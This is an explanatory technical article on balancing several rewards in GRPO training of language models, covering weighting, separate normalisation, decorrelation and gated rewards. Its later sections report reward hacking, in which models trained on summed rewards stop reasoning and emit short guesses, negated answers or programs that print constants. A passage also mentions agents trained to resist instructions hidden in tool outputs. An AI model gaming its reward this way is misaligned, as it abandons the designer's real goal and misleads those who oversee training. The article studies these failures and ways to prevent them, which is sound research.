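When several rewards score the same response, the designer chooses a weight for each, for example 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity. A weight sets how much each point of its reward adds to the total. The weights alone don't set the rewards' relative priority, because a reward's effect on training also depends on how much its scores differ between responses.

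### A weight multiplies a difference

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward can affect the update only if it varies among them. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and let $z_{k,i}$ be the score of response $i$ on that reward, measured in standard deviations from the group's mean. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, the advantage of response $i$ is

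$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,z_{k,i}.$$

The effective weight of reward $k$ is $w_k\sigma_k$. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this for an unweighted sum of rewards, where each reward's effective weight is its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a short answer earns 1 point, and both rewards have a weight of 1. The model writes one correct answer and one short one.

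| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.09 |
| Correct and long | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |

The correctness reward has a standard deviation of 5, and the brevity reward has one of 0.5. Being correct raises the advantage by 1.99 and being short raises it by 0.20, so correctness has ten times the influence despite the equal weights. Brevity would need a weight of 10 to match it.

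Now suppose all four responses are correct and two of them are short. The totals are 11, 11, 10 and 10, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Being short now raises the advantage by 2, ten times as much as before. Correctness would have no influence even with a weight of 1,000, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The same happens on a problem so hard that all four responses are wrong.

Giving brevity a tiny weight doesn't help when it is the only reward that varies within a group, because GRPO then cancels any weight on it. At a weight of 0.01, the advantages are still 1 and −1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents that received a small extra reward at each step. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range left the largest advantages between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and training collapsed at every setting.

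*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already described GRPO's bias towards rewards with high variance, and proposed reweighting the rewards automatically to remove it. Whether the bias is a fault depends on whether the points reflect how much each result is worth. If a correct answer really is worth ten times as much as a short one, the advantages in the table are right.

### Normalising each reward separately

In a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards before normalising them. Their smallest example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response totals 0 and the other 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response has now earned both rewards. (The values are 0.71 instead of 1 because the paper divides by the sample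 standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one used above.)

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward first and adds the results:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the score of response $i$ on reward $k$ and $\mu_k$ is the group's mean. A second normalisation over the whole batch stops the updates from growing as the designer adds rewards. Before that step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

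With equal weights, GDPO also learns nothing from a group of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues mistakenly use this group as an example of how GDPO can learn when every response has the same total.

The two methods can treat responses with equal totals differently. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* gives the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can score identically. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves in general that adding first gives the same advantage to every combination of rewards with the same weighted sum, whereas normalising first generally does not. This is a loss only if the designer doesn't mean the weights literally, because giving accuracy and brevity equal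 weight implies that those two responses are equally good.

The table shows what a weight of $w_k$ amounts to under each method, ignoring factors that all rewards in a group share.

| Method | Weight on one point of reward | Weight on one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | $w_k$ | $w_k\sigma_k$ |
| Normalise, then add (GDPO) | $w_k/\sigma_k$ | $w_k$ |

Unless all the rewards have the same spread, the same weights set different balances on the raw and normalised scales. Normalising each reward before adding makes sense when the units are arbitrary, as with reward model scores. But when the points express real priorities, normalising replaces the designer's trade-offs with ones that depend on the group used for normalisation.

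Those trade-offs can be strange when a reward barely varies. Suppose correctness scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.25 and format scores have one of 0.05. After dividing by these standard deviations, an extra 0.1 in correctness adds 0.4 to the advantage, while an extra 0.1 in format adds 2. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GDPO therefore ranks a less correct response above a more correct one, and proposes lowering an objective's weight as its average score nears the maximum.

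Small differences between scores may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in its update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation exposes each one to this problem separately.

### Tests on tool calls and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The models generated four responses to each prompt. They also tested GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The table gives the smaller model's percentage scores on a standard benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

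| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

With the larger model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The 0% result is surprising because the variant without the standard deviation follows the weighted sum most faithfully. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, for a single binary reward, this variant's expected update is a constant times the gradient of the average success rate. The same argument applies to a weighted sum. A model that calls the right tools in the right format should still get the highest total, so the weighted sum probably had the optimum that the designers intended.

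The more likely problem is that 100 training steps were too few to learn the format. In a group where the responses tie on correctness and half have the right format, GRPO gives advantages of 1 and −1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, while differences in correctness can produce advantages as large as 3. Updates about correctness therefore outweigh updates about format. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to unstable training.

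Removing the standard deviation isn't always harmful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a noisy score from a reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on math competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME'24 problems, followed by the percentage of responses over the limit.

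| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-Instruct, 4 billion | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards, although every model lost some accuracy during training. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward started to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

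When the rewards were for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher on four coding benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) proposed the same separate normalisation for a 2-billion-parameter model that identifies aircraft, flowers and cars. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes any reward that every response earns. Their explanation, that the format reward dominates the total once every response earns it, therefore can't be right.

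Other researchers have found smaller advantages for GDPO, or none. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calls with two, three and four rewards. With two rewards, accuracy on new prompts was 0.474 for GDPO and 0.479 for GRPO. With three, it was 0.446 for GDPO and 0.397 for GRPO, though GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With four, the two methods were almost equal.

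*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on four coding models with seven rewards. The two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher on the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) published one project's training logs, in which none of four versions of separate normalisation beat a single gated reward. However, one of those runs was unstable or crashed, and another ran out of memory.

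GDPO's benefits therefore seem to depend on the rewards. In its first tool-calling test, the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, so normalising them separately shifted much of the influence to format. Raising the format weight might have had a similar effect, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### What separate normalisation optimises

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work this out for GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's response to a given prompt earns the reward. The policy-gradient rule from the first section gives

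$$\nabla_\theta p = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r$ is its reward, with $p$ as the baseline. The standard deviation of such a reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a very large group, the measured mean and standard deviation approach these true values, so dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

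The last step holds because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Training therefore follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of $p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that statisticians have long used the same function to even out the variance of measured proportions.

GDPO does this to each reward separately and then adds the results. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of earning reward $k$ on prompt $x$, training climbs

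$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k w_k \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k(x)}\Big].$$

The derivation ignores clipping and any KL penalty, and treats the final normalisation over the batch as a constant factor. Olaleye and colleagues derive the same gradient in a different way, showing that GDPO gives each reward a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt.

A percentage point of success is therefore worth more when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. With a large group, raising a format reward from 98.5% to 99.5% adds about five times as much to the total as raising correctness from 49.5% to 50.5%. The effect is weaker in practice because real groups are small, so a rare failure often doesn't appear in the group. The table's values for a small gain in success rate come from Davis and Recht's exact formula for small groups.

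| Success rate | Group of 4 | Group of 16 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 99% | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.05 |

With four responses per prompt, a percentage point of success counts nearly the same at every success rate, so for binary rewards GDPO is close to a fixed weighted sum. Olaleye and colleagues note that with groups of four the reweighting matters mainly for continuous rewards. With 16 responses, as in the mathematics tests, a point counts almost twice as much at a 99% success rate as at 50%.

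If one policy has the highest possible success rate on every reward and every prompt, it still has the highest total after these changes, because each arcsine term rises with its success rate. Davis and Recht likewise note that, for a single reward, any increasing function of $p$ has the same optimum if the model can answer every prompt correctly, though training may take a different path.

When the rewards conflict, the sum of arcsines can have a different optimum from the weighted sum. Suppose a response can earn only one of three rewards, with weights of 1.1, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is highest when the model always earns the first. The sum of arcsines is highest when the model earns the first about 43% of the time and each of the others about 28%, because the arcsine curve is steep near zero. That mixture may suit a designer who wants variety, but it doesn't maximize the weighted sum.

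The guarantee of Pareto optimality can also fail, even with a single reward for correct answers. If a model can't improve on one prompt without getting worse on another, one policy might succeed 75% of the time on both prompts, while another succeeds 50% of the time on the first and 98% on the second. The second policy has a lower average success rate, 74% against 75%, but a higher sum of arcsines, 4.43 against 4.19. Training on the sum of arcsines therefore favors the second policy, even though it is worse on the only objective.

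Ordinary GRPO has the same problem with a single reward. With several rewards, it keeps the designer's relative weights within each prompt, because it divides all the rewards by the same number. GDPO changes the relative weights even within a prompt.

### Halving a weight

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing the weights controls the balance. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of responses over the length limit by at most 0.4 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the length weight was 0.25.

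Their explanation is that the model learns to be brief far more easily than it learns to solve hard problems. Another explanation is the arithmetic of the weighted sum. On any one problem, going over the limit lowers the reward by $w$ points, where $w$ is the length weight, so it increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. At a weight of 1, that is impossible. At 0.5, the extra length must add more than 50 percentage points to the chance of success, which is likely to happen on few problems. At 0.25, it must add more than 25 points.

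GDPO further weakens the weights' control over the balance. If the model stays within the length limit 99% of the time and answers correctly 50% of the time, then with groups of 16, a length weight of 0.5 counts almost as much as a correctness weight of 1.

Changing the reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gated the length reward so that only correct answers earned it. The table shows the results for the same model on AIME, with both weights at 1.

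| Which responses earn the length reward | Method | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| All short ones | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| All short ones | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Short and correct ones | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Short and correct ones | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With gating and GDPO, the model became more accurate than before training and still kept most responses short. The weights also began to work as expected. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses with both methods.

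### Rewards that move together

Normalising each reward separately gives them all the same spread, but some rewards measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a designer adds three normalised scores, one for correctness and two from judges of style, each with a weight of 1. The two style scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with correctness. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1+2\times 0.9} \approx 1.95$, so style affects the advantage almost twice as much as correctness does.

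Bai and colleagues at Meituan try to correct this with Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO). The first of its two steps replaces GDPO's normalisation, which can let one response dominate. If one response in 16 earns a binary reward, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so that one response accounts for half of the total absolute advantage.

RDPO instead sorts the scores $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots$ and compresses the gap between each pair of neighbours:

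$$\text{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1}-r_j}{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ measures the typical spread of that reward across the whole batch, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the gaps are compressed. The method places the responses between 0 and 1 in proportion to the compressed gaps, then converts these positions into values from a bell curve, so an extreme score stays the highest but is no longer so far above the rest.

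The second step is whitening, which removes correlations. If $\mathbf{A}_i$ is the vector of normalised scores for response $i$ and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the new advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{A}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so the formula adds up the whitened scores. In the example with two judges, whitening multiplies each style score by about 0.73 and leaves correctness unchanged. The standard deviation of the style part falls from 1.95 to 1.41, which is what two unrelated judges would have produced.

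Whitening can't change the balance between two rewards with equal weights and equal variances, because it multiplies both by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. Three of the four tasks in Meituan's training mixture had only two rewards (the fourth, general writing, had three), so whitening's main effect in that mixture was probably to change how much each task counted in the batch.

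Bai and colleagues first compared the methods on a small model.

| Method | Instructions | Mathematics | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.64 | 59.58 | 12.90 | 30.10 | 82.93 |
| GRPO | 76.52 | 60.21 | 13.30 | 26.10 | 82.93 |
| GDPO | 78.56 | 58.54 | 14.00 | 24.00 | 83.54 |
| GDPO with the new normalisation | 81.70 | 59.69 | 12.30 | 27.50 | 85.37 |
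| GDPO with whitening | 81.33 | 60.31 | 13.80 | 25.20 | 84.15 |
| RDPO (both) | 83.55 | 60.42 | 14.40 | 21.50 | 85.37 |

RDPO was the best method for following instructions but the worst for creative writing, where every method made the model worse. When used to train Meituan's much larger LongCat-Flash model, RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks and raised the creative-writing score from 70.6 to 89.0, compared with 82.5 for GRPO. This is the only test of these methods on a large model, but it did not include GDPO, so it can't show whether removing correlations adds anything to separate normalisation.

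Whitening can go badly wrong when the weights are unequal. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards of weights $a > b > 0$, it gives the second reward a negative weight whenever

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

If two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening them to remove their correlation makes the second reward's effective weight negative when that correlation is above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training discourages the second reward.

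This happened in an experiment on school mathematics problems. The second reward was given only to correct answers stated in a set format, so the two rewards were almost identical at first. With whitening, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because correct answers in the wrong format had the largest advantages. With GDPO, both rewards rose.

CorrGRPO leaves the weighted sum alone and changes only the number that divides it. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a wide spread can dominate GRPO's denominator. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards supplies 91% of it, although the other two are strongly correlated with each other. They replace the covariances with correlations:

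$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}},$$

where $R_i$ is the weighted sum for response $i$, $\mu$ is its mean in the group, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$. In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator above zero.

Every response in the group has the same denominator, so CorrGRPO can't change the balance between rewards within a prompt, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. It changes how much each prompt counts. If only one reward varies in a group, the denominator is 1 and the advantage is the difference from the mean. For example, when every answer is correct and brevity has a weight of 0.01, the advantages are 0.005 and −0.005, whereas GRPO would cancel the weight and give 1 and −1.

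CorrGRPO's average score on the coding models was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. The largest model solved 24.1% of the LeetCode test problems with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO, but fewer of its programs ran without errors. In tool calling, CorrGRPO gained 1.4 to 4.2 points over GRPO on one test, but that is only one to three of the test's 80 examples. On a larger benchmark, it gained 1.1 to 3.9 points.

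Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. They gave equal weight to the rewards for completing the task and resisting the attack. On the test that matched the training environment, replacing GRPO with CorrGRPO raised a combined score for both goals from 60.1 to 89.6 on the smallest model and by 1.5 points on the middle one, but lowered it by 0.6 points on the largest. On the smallest model, GRPO blocked every attack but completed only 52% of tasks when there was no attack, while CorrGRPO let 1.5% of attacks succeed and completed 95% of those tasks. The largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

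## How can adding a secondary reward destroy the main skill?

A badly balanced sum of rewards often lowers a model's accuracy by a few points, but it can also destroy the model's main skill. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model stopped reasoning and answered each problem with a guess about nine tokens long. Neither reward was faulty, because the guesses were short and the checker did recognise correct answers.

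Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training while doing worse by the designer's true preferences. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when the way the rewards are combined causes it. In their definition, for every policy that maximises the combined reward, the designer would prefer some policy with a lower combined reward.

### A model with an easy reward and a hard one

The paper's explanation uses a single prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for correctness and the secondary one for brevity. The policy chooses among three actions: one that earns nothing, an "easy" one for pursuing the secondary reward, and a "hard" one for pursuing the primary reward.

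The task has two parameters. The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that the hard action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Secondary reward only | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

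Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and each reward has a weight of 1. The easy action always earns the secondary reward and earns the primary reward 10% of the time, for an expected total of 1.10. The hard action earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the secondary reward 10% of the time, for an expected total of 1.01. The easy action has the higher total, although it solves the problem far less often.

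With a weight of $w_P$ on the primary reward and $w_A$ on the secondary one, the hard action's total minus the easy action's total is

$$\big(w_P[\eta + (1-\eta)\rho] + w_A\eta\big) - \big(w_P\eta + w_A\big) = (1-\eta)(\rho\, w_P - w_A).$$

The hard action therefore has the larger total only if $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. Greater compatibility narrows the gap between the two totals but never changes which is larger. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and no response can earn both rewards, correctness must have more than 20 times the weight of brevity. At a success rate of 1%, the ratio must exceed 100.

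The easy action maximises the equal-weight sum. It is also Pareto-optimal, because the hard action does worse on the secondary reward. But it is not the intended optimum if the designer's true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. Under those weights, the hard action is worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19. If the designer valued the two rewards equally, choosing the easy action would not count as hacking.

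Using the true weights may not satisfy the designer either. Suppose a correct answer is worth ten times as much as a short one, and the model solves a problem 5% of the time. A short guess then has a higher expected value than a long attempt to solve the problem. A designer who still objects to the guess probably wants correctness to take strict priority over brevity, which fixed weights can't express.

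### Why the starting point doesn't matter

Li and colleagues prove a more general result for every rule whose combined reward stays the same when the two scores are swapped. The rule must also give more for earning one reward than for earning none, and at least as much for earning both as for earning one. If $\rho$ and $\eta$ are below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the easy action towards 1, even if the policy initially strongly favours the hard action.

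The proof pairs the outcomes of the two actions. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise the easy action earns one reward, while the hard action earns one only with probability $\rho$. The easy action therefore never earns less than the hard one and sometimes earns more. Since a response's advantage in GRPO rises with its own reward, the easy action has the higher average advantage whatever the other responses in the group are.

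The hard action can still become more likely at first. In one calculation, the policy initially chose the hard action 45% of the time, the easy action 5% and the useless action 50%. Training first favoured the hard action, because it earned more reward than the useless one, and then shifted to the easy action, which reached a probability of 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem describes average updates without sampling noise, so it predicts where training leads but not how long it takes. It also keeps the success rate $\rho$ fixed, whereas a real model should get better at the hard task with practice. But with equal weights, even a perfect success rate would only make the two actions tie.

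The theorem does not cover normalising each reward separately. In the same calculation, separate normalisation also ended at the easy action when $\eta$ was 0.1, but kept the hard action when $\eta$ was 0.2.

### Guesses, minus signs and empty programs

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The primary reward was always for correctness, and each test added one of four secondary rewards:

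- **Short answer:** the response has fewer than 200 tokens.
- **Negative answer:** the final answer is below zero, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. This imitates a flaw in a grader.
- **Fast program:** the code runs in less than 60 milliseconds.
- **Instant exit:** the code finishes in less than 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

The table shows pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. Each cell lists the smaller model's score, then the larger model's. With gating, a response receives the secondary reward only if it is correct.

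| Training reward | Short answer | Negative answer | Fast program | Instant exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 / 0.076 | 0.140 / 0.076 | 0.176 / 0.459 | 0.176 / 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 / 0.634 | 0.481 / 0.634 | 0.325 / 0.593 | 0.325 / 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 / 0.220 | 0.026 / 0.041 | 0.096 / 0.350 | 0.000 / 0.108 |
| Equal sum, no standard deviation | 0.174 / 0.212 | 0.036 / 0.039 | 0.132 / 0.391 | 0.008 / 0.075 |
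| Separate normalisation | 0.151 / 0.217 | 0.033 / 0.021 | 0.148 / 0.372 | 0.016 / 0.123 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 / 0.213 | 0.040 / 0.616 | – | – |
| Reward only for earning both | 0.142 / 0.219 | 0.387 / 0.051 | – | – |
| Gating | 0.453 / 0.581 | 0.494 / 0.632 | 0.355 / 0.595 | 0.335 / 0.585 |

When the rewards were added with equal weight, the models learned to put a minus sign on their answers or to write programs that printed a constant without reading the input. A constrained version of the mathematics training failed in much the same way.

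The larger model's 0.220 on short answers is better than its score before training, but the improvement doesn't show that it learned to solve problems. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so it probably reached the limit on many problems before finishing. After training on the sum, the model was right 20.7% of the time with one attempt and 22.0% with four, which suggests it kept making the same guess.

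The model trained on the equal sum was worse at math than the gated model, but its guesses still earned a higher total reward. It averaged 0.207 for correctness and 1.000 for brevity, for a total of 1.207. The gated model averaged 0.438 for correctness and 0.705 for brevity, for a total of 1.143.

Larger models also lost accuracy. With the reward for negative answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training. A designer who stopped the run early would have missed the collapse. With the brevity reward, the same model's accuracy fluctuated and ended at 57.9%.

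Two Llama models also collapsed when rewarded for negative answers, but rewarding brevity did less damage under some rules for combining the rewards. When the two rewards were added with equal weight, the 8-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy between 55% and 62% by reasoning within the 128-token limit used for Llama. An easy secondary reward therefore doesn't always lead to guessing, especially if the model can earn it while doing useful work.

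### Why a smaller weight may only delay the collapse

Giving the secondary reward less weight does not reliably prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for correctness-only training. The larger model did not collapse with the same reward at a weight of 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model can fail for another.

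When the secondary weight is 0.3 or more, the collapsed policy has a higher weighted total than the policy trained on correctness alone, but at the lowest weights its total is lower. In the negative-answer test, with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the secondary reward, the smaller model's final policy earned an average of 0.124, while the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.283. Training therefore failed to maximise the weighted sum here, as well as missing the intended optimum.

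The likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any weight on the secondary reward when no response in the group is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce no correct answer in about 66% of groups of eight attempts.

Li and colleagues calculated how small the secondary weight must be for the hard action to win when $\eta = 0$. The table gives the largest safe weight as a fraction of the primary weight. Without the standard deviation, this limit is $\rho$. Including the standard deviation can make the limit depend on where training starts.

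| Primary success rate | Without standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with the hard action | GRPO, starting mostly with the easy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

With GRPO, a secondary reward is less likely to destroy the main skill on easy problems than with the plain weighted sum, but more likely to on hard ones. Since a training set usually contains both, a single weight may not be safe for all of it. The published runs that didn't divide by the standard deviation used only equal weights, so they don't show whether unequal weights would have worked without that rescaling.

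### Paying the secondary reward only for correct answers

With $R_P$ and $R_A$ for the primary and secondary rewards, the gated reward that Li and colleagues use is

$$R = \frac{R_P(1+\lambda R_A)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R_P + \lambda R_P R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1. The right-hand side is still a weighted sum, but its second reward is for being both correct and short.

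In the earlier example, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the hard action now earns 0.505 and the easy one 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that training converges to the hard action from any starting point, for any positive $\lambda$, if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

Gating also made the larger Qwen model's responses 44% shorter than they were with correctness-only training. With gating, about 33% of responses were both correct and short, compared with 21% with the equal sum and 12% with correctness-only training.

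Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short did much worse, with 20.5% of responses meeting both conditions. The gated model would have scored higher under that rule than the model trained on it. A long correct answer earns nothing under the rule, so the model gets no reward for learning to solve a problem at length before it learns to solve it briefly.

Gating does not give correctness strict priority. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with long reasoning and 45% of the time with short reasoning. With $\lambda = 1$, long attempts receive an average reward of 0.40 and short ones 0.45, so the reward favours the less accurate method. The theorem does not cover this trade-off because it assumes that both actions earn the two rewards together equally often.

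The trade-off may explain why gating lost accuracy on Llama. The two gated models reached 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for both when trained on correctness alone. A smaller bonus should in theory reduce the loss, but the smaller Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4, with no clear trend. That model also gave short answers that earned no bonus. At $\lambda = 1$, 39% of its responses were short and wrong.

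Other experiments support gating when a program can check the primary reward. In *H$^2$R* (2026), a correct mathematics answer receives a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on a score for its reasoning, and a wrong answer receives 0. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with none. These figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the test may have been small. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong responses scored at least 3 of the 4 points needed for full reasoning credit.

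*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trained a model to rewrite examples for fine-tuning another model. When unsuitable rewrites could also earn the secondary rewards, the share of rewrites that passed the checks fell from 74.96% to 71.58%, and the fine-tuned model's average mathematics score fell from 21.12 to 19.52. Gating withholds secondary rewards from outputs that fail the main requirement. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, adopted it after a search agent exploited a sum of rewards, and Liu and colleagues applied the same idea by giving a length reward only to correct answers.

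### Can training identify the reward to trust?

Li and colleagues choose the primary reward for a gate by experiment rather than asking the designer to name it. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy moves from the original. They use the reward that causes the least movement as the gate, then restart training from the original model.

They reason that an exploitable reward leads to behaviour that the original model almost never showed, so they measure the KL divergence on text written by the trained copy. Suppose 5% of a copy's responses follow a new pattern that the original would produce once in a million, and nothing else changes. The divergence is then about 0.49. It would be about 0.05 if measured on the original model's text, because the new pattern would almost never appear there.

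The method chose correctness in all eight combinations of model and secondary reward. The secondary reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much movement per token. These tests had an obvious right answer, however, and the method has several weaknesses:

- **It favours rewards that teach nothing.** If every response already earns a reward, GRPO makes no update and the model doesn't move. The method would choose that reward, and a gate that is always open prevents nothing.
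- **It can favour a common shortcut.** In the model with three actions, the movement is minus the logarithm of the chosen action's initial probability. If the original policy takes the easy action 30% of the time and the hard one 5%, the movements are 1.2 and 3.0, so the method would trust the wrong reward.
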